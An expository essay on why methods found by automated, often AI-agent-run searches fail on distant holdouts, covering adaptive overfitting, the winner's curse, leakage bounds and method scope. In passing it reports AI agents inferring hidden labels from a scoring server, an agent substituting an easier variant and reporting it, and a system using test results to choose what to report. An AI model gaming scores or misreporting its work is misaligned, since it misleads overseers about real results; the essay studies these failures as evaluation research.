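# Overfitting or Limited Scope: Interpreting Methods That Fail on Distant Holdouts

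## The question a far-holdout failure raises

An automated method search is a loop that proposes many methods for a task, scores them and builds on the best. A method here is a procedure someone could write down and reuse, such as a recipe for training a language model or a rule for picking test questions. AI agents now often run the whole loop. They read earlier work, write code, run an experiment, look at the score and decide what to try next. One search can test more than a hundred methods in a couple of days.

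The models, datasets and tasks whose scores guide the search make up its development set. A high score there is weak evidence that a method is good, because the search keeps any method that scores high, regardless of why. Researchers therefore set some material aside for testing. A near holdout is unseen material from the same source as the development set, or nearly the same one, such as different questions from the same collection. A far holdout is a different kind of material, such as a model from another family, or mathematics problems when the development set contained only chat.

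Some methods score well on data similar to their development data but fail on distant holdouts. Such a failure is consistent with two explanations. The search may have fitted peculiarities of its development data, so that the method was never as good as it looked. In that case, researchers should distrust the original score. Or the method may be sound but work in a narrower domain than people hoped, in which case researchers should keep it and restrict the claim.

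In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a small search with this pattern. They study computer-use agents, AI models that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Full benchmarks for these agents are expensive, so they asked a coding agent to find a way to pick 32 of the 107 tasks that would still predict a model's full score. The coding agent had results from six models. The evaluation fitted each candidate method on five of them and measured its error in predicting the sixth, rotating through all six. The coding agent saw only that error, and a seventh model's results stayed hidden. Over 34 candidates, the visible error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the search had overfitted the six models, which is hard to dispute given the near-zero visible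 error. But one hidden model is only one data point, and whether it counts as a near or a far holdout depends on how closely it resembles the other six.

### The weak-to-strong search

A larger case comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), which described a team of AI agents at Anthropic that searched for solutions to an open research problem.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They first train a small model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the weak performance. That small model then labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and a large model trains on those labels; the large model's accuracy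 is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they train the large model on correct labels, to see what it could do with a perfect teacher. This last figure is the strong ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

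In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), the weak teacher scored 64.70% on a set of science questions, the student 77.90% and the ceiling model 93.40%. The student recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 0.46. PGR is negative when the student scores below its teacher. On another dataset, one training variant produced a student that scored 62.22% against the teacher's 64.91%, for a PGR of −0.11. Each point of accuracy also changes PGR more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a better teacher on the same science questions, the gap shrank to 9.6 points, and one point of accuracy was worth about 0.10 of PGR, up from 0.035.

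Wen and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. They built three tasks, each with two possible answers, and tested each task on data from the same source as the training data ("in-distribution") and on data from a different or harder source ("out-of-distribution").

| Task | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
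|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics: is this answer correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code: is this program correct | TACO problems, easy to medium | TACO problems, medium-hard to very hard |

For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four previously published methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the task. Each had its own sandbox and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best PGR was 0.97.

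The 0.97 is a development score, so the evidence about generality has to come from somewhere else. The researchers had removed all labels from the agents' sandboxes, but an agent could submit predictions to a remote server as often as it liked and get a PGR back. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Others changed the prediction on a single test example and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose or fell. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. But even the agents that didn't use such hacks used the test score to guide their work, and Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was "essentially" a validation set. By the definitions above, all the chat test data, including the out-of-distribution split, belonged to the development set.

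### Three transfers

The researchers first tested two ideas from chat on mathematics and code, which they had kept out of the search. They could retune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) but not add or remove components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that the top-scoring idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score is about half the idea's chat score but still double the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code.

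Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to the idea's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers the strong model gives before any training on the task. These predictions are much weaker on code than on mathematics.

The remaining transfer was a bigger jump, to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a different chat dataset and Anthropic's own training infrastructure. Accounts disagree about which method the team tried. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the effect of the winning method "vanished". The more specific technical write-up describes an idea with a chat PGR of 0.78. The team evaluated only one idea on Sonnet 4, so the trial provides no evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

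The idea Wen and colleagues did try corrects the teacher's labels. The untrained strong model compares the two replies under several wordings and in both orders, and they record how strong its preference is each time. A statistical model uses these preferences and the teacher's confidence to estimate how often the weak teacher errs on each type of example. Bayes' rule turns that estimate into corrected labels, the student trains on them, and the estimate is run again with the student's own predictions. On Sonnet 4 the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within noise. The untrained model's preferences on the production data were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, and that the model might have identified the better reply if asked differently. They had only tried a forced one-token choice between A and B, without letting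 the model reason first.

Another of their findings is the most awkward for anyone who hopes to catch bad methods with a standard holdout. On mathematics and code, some agents found ideas that scored high by exploiting patterns in how the researchers had built the data. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. In the code task, the programs came from several language models, and an agent worked out how to group them by the model that had written them and which groups were more often right. Ideas of this type passed the out-of-distribution tests, probably because the harder problems were built the same way as the easier ones and so contained the same patterns. A test set labeled "out-of-distribution" can therefore still share the patterns that a bad method exploits.

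The team proposed letting agents search on several domains at once and then testing on entirely new datasets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents trained small models to reduce faults such as prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the data it processes. The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the headroom (the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one) a method closed. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When one team searched on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its top method closed 70.9% of the headroom there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Breadth in the development set therefore seems to help a good deal. However, the unseen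 benchmarks were moderately distant, because Chen and colleagues deliberately picked ones that test the same mechanism in a new scenario, domain or format.

### Mundane causes

When a method fails on a distant holdout, one possible explanation is that the search that produced it overfitted the development data. The technical version of this is adaptive overfitting, in which repeatedly using the same finite test data to choose between methods inflates the score. Another possible explanation is that the method needs some property of a model or task that the far holdout lacks. Neither explanation is worth considering until someone has shown that the far test actually tested the method.

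Biologists face a similar problem when they fail to replicate an experiment. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* lists three possible explanations: the original finding was false, the replication was flawed or too small, or both results are correct and some difference in conditions mattered more than anyone thought. The second explanation is uninteresting, but it should be ruled out first.

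The first thing to check is the port, the reimplementation of the method in its new setting. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, includes a run in which the agent wrote its own version of a paper's baseline. This baseline scored 54.21%, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The agent built on it anyway, and its version of the full method peaked at 40.82%, compared with a published 65.9%. Anybody who saw only the last pair of numbers might conclude that the method does not work. In another run, the agent replaced the variant it was supposed to test with one that was easier to implement, and reported that result instead. A sensible precaution is to run the port on the original development material first, because if it can't reproduce the original score, its score in the new setting can't be used to judge the method.

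Poor tuning is harder to spot, because a badly tuned method can look almost exactly like one with limited scope. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The speedup of the best new ones over the standard AdamW fell to 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters, so they seemed useful only for small models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, then found a speedup near 1.4 times for three of the new optimizers, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly with model size. With incorrect scaling, the speedup quickly vanished as models grew.

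Small differences in loss matter in this comparison because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. They also admit that differences in set-up make the studies difficult to reconcile fully. Poor tuning can produce a false success as well as a false failure, because a poorly tuned baseline makes the new method look better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* attributes many of the originally claimed speedups to insufficient tuning, since fair sweeps removed most of the advantage.

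The evaluation itself may also cause the failure. The far benchmark may have wrong labels, the model may misread the format, or there may be nothing left to gain. Before admitting any benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to check that the labels were right and that the responses showed the fault in question rather than confusion about the task. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, because a higher score leaves little room for improvement and a lower one may mean the model lacks the underlying capability, in which case no method of the kind under test could help.

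Too little statistical power is perhaps the easiest cause to overlook, since "no significant gain" is easily read as "no gain". Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability, but they acknowledge that with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, their check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. All ten of the methods they reported passed, even though instruction-following got worse under every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

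PGR makes the problem worse. If a student scores 88% on 200 questions, the 95% interval is about 4.5 points either way. When the teacher and ceiling are 9.6 points apart, as in the second example from Lang and colleagues, 4.5 points is almost half the PGR scale, before counting any error in the teacher and ceiling scores.

The Sonnet 4 result does poorly on this list. The effect was too small to distinguish from noise, and the people who ran the trial suspect their implementation was wrong. The result should count for very little on either side, regardless of the headlines.

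A mundane cause is still possible for the failure on code, but it is no longer the obvious guess. The same team transferred both ideas and had the chance to retune them. The top-scoring idea reached 0.47 on the same code task, so there was room to improve and the evaluation could detect a gain.

The remaining disagreement is whether the idea has limited scope or overfits the chat data. If it requires good zero-shot predictions, it is sound for tasks where the student already has a fair idea of the answer, and code is outside its scope. But nine agents with unlimited access to chat scores would also have found the idea if it only suited that chat data. Wen and colleagues write that their agents' ideas tend to exploit structures specific to the data and models they were discovered on, which fits both explanations. Their explanation also came after the result, and *Investigating the replicability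 of preclinical cancer biology* warns that people easily confuse proposing a reason for a failure with having evidence for it. To get evidence, someone would have to measure the quality of the zero-shot predictions on a new task, say in advance whether the idea will work there, and then run it.

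## Overfitting by search

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold in new examples. A search for methods can similarly overfit to the development set, because a candidate may score higher partly due to features peculiar to that set. A method found by search is overfitted to the extent that its gain over a baseline depends on those features.

Sometimes a search overfits to the particular sample, which is called adaptive overfitting. In a test of 200 questions, one candidate will get a few extra answers right by luck, and the search picks that candidate. Testing it on another 200 questions from the same source will reveal the problem, because the gain will shrink or disappear.

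At other times the search finds a development-specific regularity, a real pattern that holds throughout the development material, including fresh samples of it, but not beyond. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics task, for example, the most frequent answer was often correct. A method that relies on such a pattern keeps its gain on a fresh near holdout (near material that researchers collect or open only after the search has ended) but loses it on a far holdout.

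People use "overfitting" for both adaptive overfitting and reliance on a development-specific regularity, which causes confusion because the remedies differ. A larger test set reduces adaptive overfitting but does nothing about a development-specific regularity, since the extra questions contain the same pattern.

### Splitting a score drop into parts

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) developed a way to divide a drop in score by cause. They studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had tuned their models against for almost a decade. They built a new test set for each benchmark from the same image sources, using the original labeling instructions, and ran existing models on the old and new sets. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet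 set.

Call the old test set $S$ and the source it came from $D$, and call the new ones $S'$ and $D'$. $L_S$ is a model's error rate on the test set, and $L_D$ is the error rate it would have over the entire source. The rise in error from the old test set to the new one, $L_{S'} - L_S$, is then the sum of three gaps:

- the adaptivity gap, $L_D - L_S$
- the distribution gap, $L_{D'} - L_D$
- the sampling gap, $L_{S'} - L_{D'}$

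The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its three gaps add up to 10.7 points.

The adaptivity gap measures how far the old test set understates a model's true error because people used it to choose the model. The distribution gap measures how much harder the new source is for the model than the old one, and does not depend on chance. The sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, comes from the random choice of examples for the new test set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, it should stay within about 1 point 95% of the time and within 2 points 99.99% of the time, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

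We can't observe $L_D$ or $L_{D'}$ directly, so we can't tell from a single model how much of the remaining drop comes from adaptivity and how much from the change in distribution. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models, the later of which had come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have dropped further, and each extra point on the old test should have corresponded to less than one point on the new one. Instead, each extra point corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptivity was an unlikely cause.

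A searched method should be judged by its gain over a baseline, so researchers should compute the gap for each and subtract the baseline's gap from the method's. A harder test set lowers both scores, and that drop alone is not evidence against the method.

Adaptive overfitting produces an adaptivity gap. Relying on a development-specific regularity produces a distribution gap, but so does applying a sound method outside its domain. The decomposition therefore cannot distinguish overfitting from limited scope, though it can rule out adaptive overfitting. On a fresh near holdout, $D'$ and $D$ are the same, so the distribution gap is zero and any drop larger than sampling error must come from adaptivity. Recht and colleagues wanted to run this test but could not run it exactly, because they found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce someone else's source years later. Researchers who plan ahead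 can run it much more easily by collecting twice the material they need, splitting it at random and hiding one half before the search begins.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a search tries 150 candidates, all exactly as good as the baseline, and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is slightly less noise than in the earlier example of a student who scores 88% on 200 questions. The best of the 150 will look about 5 points better than the baseline.

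This figure is the noise multiplied by $\kappa_K$, the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_4$ is about 1.03, $\kappa_{16}$ about 1.77 and $\kappa_{150}$ about 2.65, so the expected inflation for the winner of 150 is 2 × 2.65 = 5.3 points. The winner's expected gain on a fresh test is zero. If you select something because its estimate is high, the estimate is probably too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

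The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates it would be 6.5 points. But it is proportional to the noise, and quadrupling the number of test questions halves the noise, so a bigger test set helps much more than a shorter search.

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the curse milder. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If true quality varies among candidates with standard deviation $s$, and $e$ is the noise in each score, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of

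$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

With $s = 0$ and $e = 2$ this gives 5.3 points, as before. With $s = 4$ it gives 2.4 points, and the winner really is about 9.5 points better than the average candidate. The winner's curse is therefore worst when the search has found no real improvement.

In the formula, $e$ should include only the noise that candidates do not share. Candidates normally all answer the same questions, so if those questions happen to be easy, every score goes up together and the choice of winner doesn't change. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, measured a selection bias of 0.27 points, while a calculation from the full noise of each score gave 1.30. Part of the difference arises because the study measured the winner against a candidate that was already well chosen rather than an average one. The calculation also replaced $\kappa_K$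 with the shortcut $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, which is too high for small searches (it gives 3.17 for 150 candidates). Still, using the ordinary standard error of a score as $e$ will probably overestimate the selection bias.

Many agent searches run in a loop, keeping a change if it scores better than the current version. If a change makes a method 2 points worse, again with 2 points of noise, it has a 16% chance of scoring higher than the current version. When it does, the measured gain averages about 1 point, and the log shows an improvement even though the method has gotten worse.

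Hu and Tang tested loops of this kind, in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as grade-school mathematics. They measured accuracy on 600 questions the loop never used. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposed changes were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the loop chose between rewrites using 16 questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

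Once a lucky version was in place, later changes had to beat its inflated score on the same 16 questions. Those that beat it overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for fresh questions. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It may also cause a loop to reject real improvements, though they could not establish how often.

None of the stricter rules for accepting changes that Hu and Tang tested beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. Correcting the final number is easier. When they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the search, the average bias disappeared. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, and a precise one would take many more fresh questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version of this correction, which repeatedly splits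 the benchmark, selects on one part and evaluates on the other.

### A bound on leakage

The winner's curse calculation counts only the candidates that a search tested. But an agent sees each score before it writes the next candidate, so the scores also influence which candidates it writes. Accounting for this requires counting every candidate the agent might have written if the scores had been different.

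Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, an audit of language models that optimize programs for graphics chips, states a bound that does this. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the true average score of the final method is no more than $r$ below its measured score, where

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

- $B$ is the range of possible scores on one test instance. If scores run from 0 to 1, $B$ is 1.
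- $k$ is the number of bits of feedback that the search received from the test material. The answer to "did this candidate beat the best so far?" is one bit.
- $N$ is the number of independent test instances that the score averages over.
- $\beta$ is the probability of failure that the researchers are willing to accept.

The proof starts with a single candidate written before the test instances are drawn. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its measured score exceeds its true score by more than $r$ is at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. A search that receives $k$ yes-or-no answers can base its next move only on the answers so far and on its own random choices, which are independent of the test data, so it can reach at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates. If each candidate has at most a $\beta/2^{k+1}$ chance of such an overestimate, the chance that any of them has one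 is at most $\beta$. Setting $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$ equal to $\beta/2^{k+1}$ and solving for $r$ gives the bound.

Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, gets one bit per round and tests on three instances, with $\beta = 0.05$. The numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 2.996 = 10.62. Dividing by 2 × 3 gives 1.77, and the square root is 1.33, so $r$ is about $1.33B$. Scores span a range of only $B$, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing $r$ to a tenth of the range would take about 530 instances. Most searches return much more than one bit per round. Gallego's search returned full decimal numbers for three configurations, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds, and reducing $r$ to a tenth of the range would take about 67,000 instances.

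The score can still be accurate when the guarantee is empty, because the bound covers the worst case, in which a search uses every bit of feedback to fit the test set. Few searches come close to that. But Gallego also proves that a search can reach inflation of the same order as the bound if its candidates can detect which test instance they are running on.

### What counts as an instance

The bound assumes that the $N$ instances are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Suppose a team develops a method on three model families, with 1,000 prompts for each. If the team claims only that the method will work on new prompts for those three families, $N$ is 3,000, and ten bits of feedback give an $r$ of $0.04B$. If the team claims that the method will work on new families, $N$ is 3, and the same ten bits give an $r$ of $1.33B$.

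This is because the 1,000 prompts for one family all share whatever is peculiar to that family. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a method's gain from one family to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation from one prompt to another within a family. With $F$ families and $n$ prompts for each, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Fn}$$

If $\tau$ is 5 points and $\sigma$ is 40, then with three families and 1,000 prompts per family, the families contribute a standard error of 2.9 points and the prompts contribute 0.7. Using ten times as many prompts would cut the 0.7 to 0.2, but only adding families would reduce the 2.9.

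Even three is probably too high. Model families are not independent samples, because developers train on overlapping data and borrow each other's designs, and researchers tend to pick families they already know. In the weak-to-strong search, both the teacher and the student were Qwen models, so $N$ was 1 for any claim about new families. Likewise, a method developed on a single chat task has an $N$ of 1 for any claim about new types of task, no matter how many conversations the task contains.

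### Limiting the feedback

If $N$ is hard to increase, researchers can reduce $k$ instead. The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, does this by limiting what an analyst can learn from the holdout. It compares a candidate's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst receives only the training score and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst receives the holdout score with noise added. After a fixed number of such disagreements, the analyst must stop using the holdout.

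The server in the weak-to-strong search had no such protection, so some agents could work out the correct labels from their scores. Noise and a budget would have made this much harder, but they would not have stopped an agent from exploiting the most-frequent-answer pattern, because that pattern was in both the training data and the holdout.

Feedback can also leak at the end, when someone picks a winner from finished candidates. Choosing among eight candidates by test score uses three bits of feedback. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether AI systems that run whole research projects do this. The researchers altered the test results so that the candidates with the best training and validation scores appeared to do badly on the test. The rate at which one system chose the top candidate fell from 78.5% under normal conditions to 43.5%. The system was evidently using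 test results to decide what to report.

A simpler precaution is to freeze the candidates before selecting one. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) had agents write covariance functions, formulas that set how strongly a statistical model relates two data points. The agents searched on one set of problems. The researchers then froze the resulting programs, chose one using new problems not used in the search, and tested it on families of problems that they had withheld altogether. They point out that the penalty for selection then depends on the number of frozen candidates, not the number of programs the agents could have written. In the derivation above, the number of frozen candidates replaces $2^{k+1}$. For 50 candidates the numerator is 6.9, compared with 10.6 for ten bits of feedback and over 1,300 for Gallego's decimal feedback.

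On the withheld families, six of the seven programs selected this way had lower prediction error than the strongest fixed alternative. The average improvement was small, at 3%, but it did carry over to new families. The forecasting part of the study shows how choosing a program by its test score on a single record could have gone wrong. The program that scored best on one greenhouse-gas record did worse than the program selected by validation on every window of two other records.

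### How large the effect is in practice

The theory allows for much more adaptive overfitting than researchers usually find. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test set. A hidden, private part decides the winner. In most competitions Kaggle splits the test set at random, so the distribution gap is zero and the difference between the public and private scores estimates the adaptivity gap. Among the best submissions, this difference was typically less than 1 point of accuracy.

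Most of the exceptions had either very small test sets or a non-random split. In one competition, contestants decoded brain recordings from seven people, and the organizers divided the public and private parts by person. There were over 4,000 recordings, but for a claim about new people, $N$ was at most 7.

Other work from that period found more overfitting. In *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods*, Basgalupp, Barros and colleagues (2020) compared four systems that search for the best classification algorithm for a dataset. Auto-WEKA overfitted its selection data, which the researchers attribute to the large number of algorithms it tried. The other three systems regularly reshuffled their training and selection data to prevent this.

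The best candidate may still have an inflated score, so *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines separate measures for an inflated score and a poor choice. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the chosen setting's error on new data and its error on the validation data that guided the search. Overtuning is how much worse the chosen setting does on new data than the best of the settings that led earlier in the search.

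Suppose the default setting has a true error of 20%. The search moves to a setting with a true error of 15%, and then to one that looks better on the validation data but has a true error of 16%. Overtuning is 1 point, a fifth of the 5 points the search had gained. If the last setting has a validation error of 12%, meta-overfitting is 4 points. If the search had stopped one step earlier, its validation score might still have been inflated, but it would have chosen the better setting.

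Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% it was severe, meaning that the final setting was worse than the default. The rates varied widely by study. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some and over 15% were severe. All these percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the true error by more than 0.001. The exclusion is reasonable because the measure divides by the improvement, but it also removes runs in which the default was best all along and every apparent improvement was noise.

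In a more recent study, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, Witting, Yan and Viering (2026) found very little overfitting by search. They ran searches of 200 evaluations each over 3,623 model configurations on 51 datasets, using half of the data splits for validation, to guide the search, and the other half for testing. The validation results were consistently a little better than the test results, but the two improved together, and no search overfitted badly enough to require early stopping.

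It is less clear how far these results apply to AI agents. Witting and colleagues' searches picked from a fixed list of configurations, most of which other researchers had sampled at random, so no candidate could have been written to suit the validation data. An agent that writes code while looking at its scores can write candidates that suit the data. The Kaggle contestants could too, but most of them faced thousands of test examples. The computer-use search by Aggarwal and colleagues, which did overfit, used only six models to score its candidates. Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions are probably a better guide than Kaggle when an agent writes its own candidates and only a few models or tasks are used to score them.

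### Complexity as a warning sign

A common rule of thumb is to suspect complicated methods of overfitting. A method with thirty components has more ways to fit chance patterns in the data than a method with three, and classical statistics predicts overfitting when a method has many adjustable parts and nothing restrains them.

*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of overfitting by search. The researchers had language models write short programs that estimate how likely another model's factual claim is to be wrong, using signals such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The search scored candidates on one dataset, PopQA, and the researchers then tested the best ones on PopQA's test set and eight other datasets of factual claims. The prompt set a limit of three features.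 The open model gpt-oss-120B stayed within it, but the Claude models wrote programs with 10 to 30 features, and these generalized better. The best Claude program was a weighted sum of 36 features.

The researchers also kept the features of two Claude programs and refitted the weights by logistic regression. The new weights were almost unrelated to the evolved ones, yet performance was similar. The researchers suggest that the evolved weights generalize slightly better, but their figures don't really support this. On the eight other datasets, refitting lowered one program's average score and raised the other's by about the same amount. The large number of features did not visibly hurt performance with either set of weights.

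Length did not reliably help either. Seleznyov and colleagues compared the number of lines in each program with its accuracy on PopQA's test set. Longer programs were consistently more accurate only when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 wrote them. The other four models, including the newer Opus 4.6, showed no consistent relationship. Since this comparison used a near holdout, it is also weak evidence about distant transfer.

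A more distant test applied the programs to a different type of task, ranking a model's longer outputs, such as summaries and translations, by quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a simple baseline scored 54.4. The five reported Claude programs scored between 53.7 and 54.5, and the eight gpt-oss programs between 50.4 and 54.4. Almost all the gains over the baseline disappeared, but the complicated programs did at least as well as the simple ones.

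The comparison is weakened by the fact that different models wrote the complicated and the simple programs. Claude may write better programs that happen to be longer. So the study is evidence against treating complexity as a sign of overfitting, but it doesn't show that complexity helps.

Simple methods can also overfit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies researchers who use a statistical model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefits, and cautions that the estimates may be more inflated with restricted models such as linear regression than with black-box models. The leakage bound is consistent with this, since it does not include the length of the program. The risk depends on how much feedback the search received and how many independent instances that feedback came from. A three-line rule that an agent chose after checking the test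 scores a thousand times therefore deserves more suspicion than a hundred-line program that someone wrote before seeing any scores.

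## A method's domain

The other explanation for a far-holdout failure is that the method is sound but has a limited domain, which is the set of models, tasks and conditions in which it works. Researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as working, such as a gain of at least 2 points over the baseline, and a stricter threshold makes the domain smaller.

*Scope*, a chapter on social-science methods, uses Hooke's law as its first example. Under this law, a spring stretches in proportion to the load on it, but only up to a certain load, beyond which the metal deforms permanently. All loads below that limit belong to the law's domain for that spring, even if nobody has measured the limit. If the manufacturer prints "up to 5 kg" on the box, that is a scope condition, a stated condition that marks where someone claims a method works and that can be checked without running the method.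 The printed limit can differ from the spring's actual limit, which determines the domain.

A prerequisite is a property that a model or task must have for the method to work. Wen and colleagues proposed one when they attributed a failure on code to the student's weak zero-shot predictions. To turn it into a scope condition, they would need a test and a threshold, such as "use this only if the untrained student gets at least 70% of 200 labeled examples right". For a defense against attacks, the condition must also cover what the attacker can do.

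*Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (Strevens, 2012) argues that the scope of a causal claim depends on the mechanism behind it, even if the scientists making the claim cannot fully specify what would interfere with that mechanism. If this is right, a method has a domain before anyone can describe it, and researchers can be mistaken about where that domain ends.

### Domains and lists of passes

One of the ideas that Wen and colleagues transferred worked on chat and mathematics but made performance worse on code. Many different domains fit these results. The idea might work wherever the student has good zero-shot predictions, or it might work on anything written in ordinary language rather than a programming language. Only the first of these domains includes easy code problems that the student already judges well, and the results do not show which domain is right.

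Patty, in *Various Thoughts and Links*, makes a similar distinction for social science. He holds that scope conditions properly come only from a theory, which explains why a conclusion needs a certain condition. He considers limits that researchers take from their own sample to be just "selection criteria", choices that are neither true nor false.

Experiments in a single setting also can't show which features of the setting mattered. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that researchers need assumptions about external validity (whether a result holds elsewhere) even to name the conditions that let a cause have its effect. The weak-to-strong search used only Qwen models, so its results can't show whether the method needs a Qwen model to work.

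Patty's rule seems too strict if it means that a boundary drawn from data is never useful. Chemists routinely draw such boundaries, with some success.

### Three ways to be outside

A method that usually improves results can make them worse when a prerequisite is missing. For example, sampling many answers from a model and returning the most common one works only if the right answer is the most common. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, voting over many samples almost always returns it. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, voting almost always returns that wrong answer, while a single sample would still be right 30% of the time.

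A method can seem to fail because the model has little room to improve. If a method halves a model's errors, a score of 60% rises to 80%, but a score of 98% rises only to 99%. With 200 questions, the standard error at 98% is about 1 point, so the second gain would be indistinguishable from noise even though the method worked equally well in both cases.

Language models sometimes favor whichever of two replies comes first. A method that cancels this preference by presenting the replies in both orders will do little to improve a model that lacks the preference, even if that model scores only 60%. *Splitting versus lumping* (Siponen, Klaavuniemi and Xiao, 2023) gives a medical example: nobody expects the same influenza vaccine to work against every type of influenza.

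Researchers can check for all of these without running the method, by measuring the baseline score, reading the baseline's errors and testing for the prerequisite. If a prerequisite is missing, they can sometimes supply it, for instance by giving the student some training on the task first. If there is no headroom, they need a harder benchmark before they can learn anything. If the target is absent, the method is unnecessary there, and its failure to help is no reason to doubt it elsewhere.

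### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have the most developed practice for stating where a model works. A QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its structure. Regulators can use these predictions when experimental data are lacking, so they need to know which chemicals a model can predict reliably.

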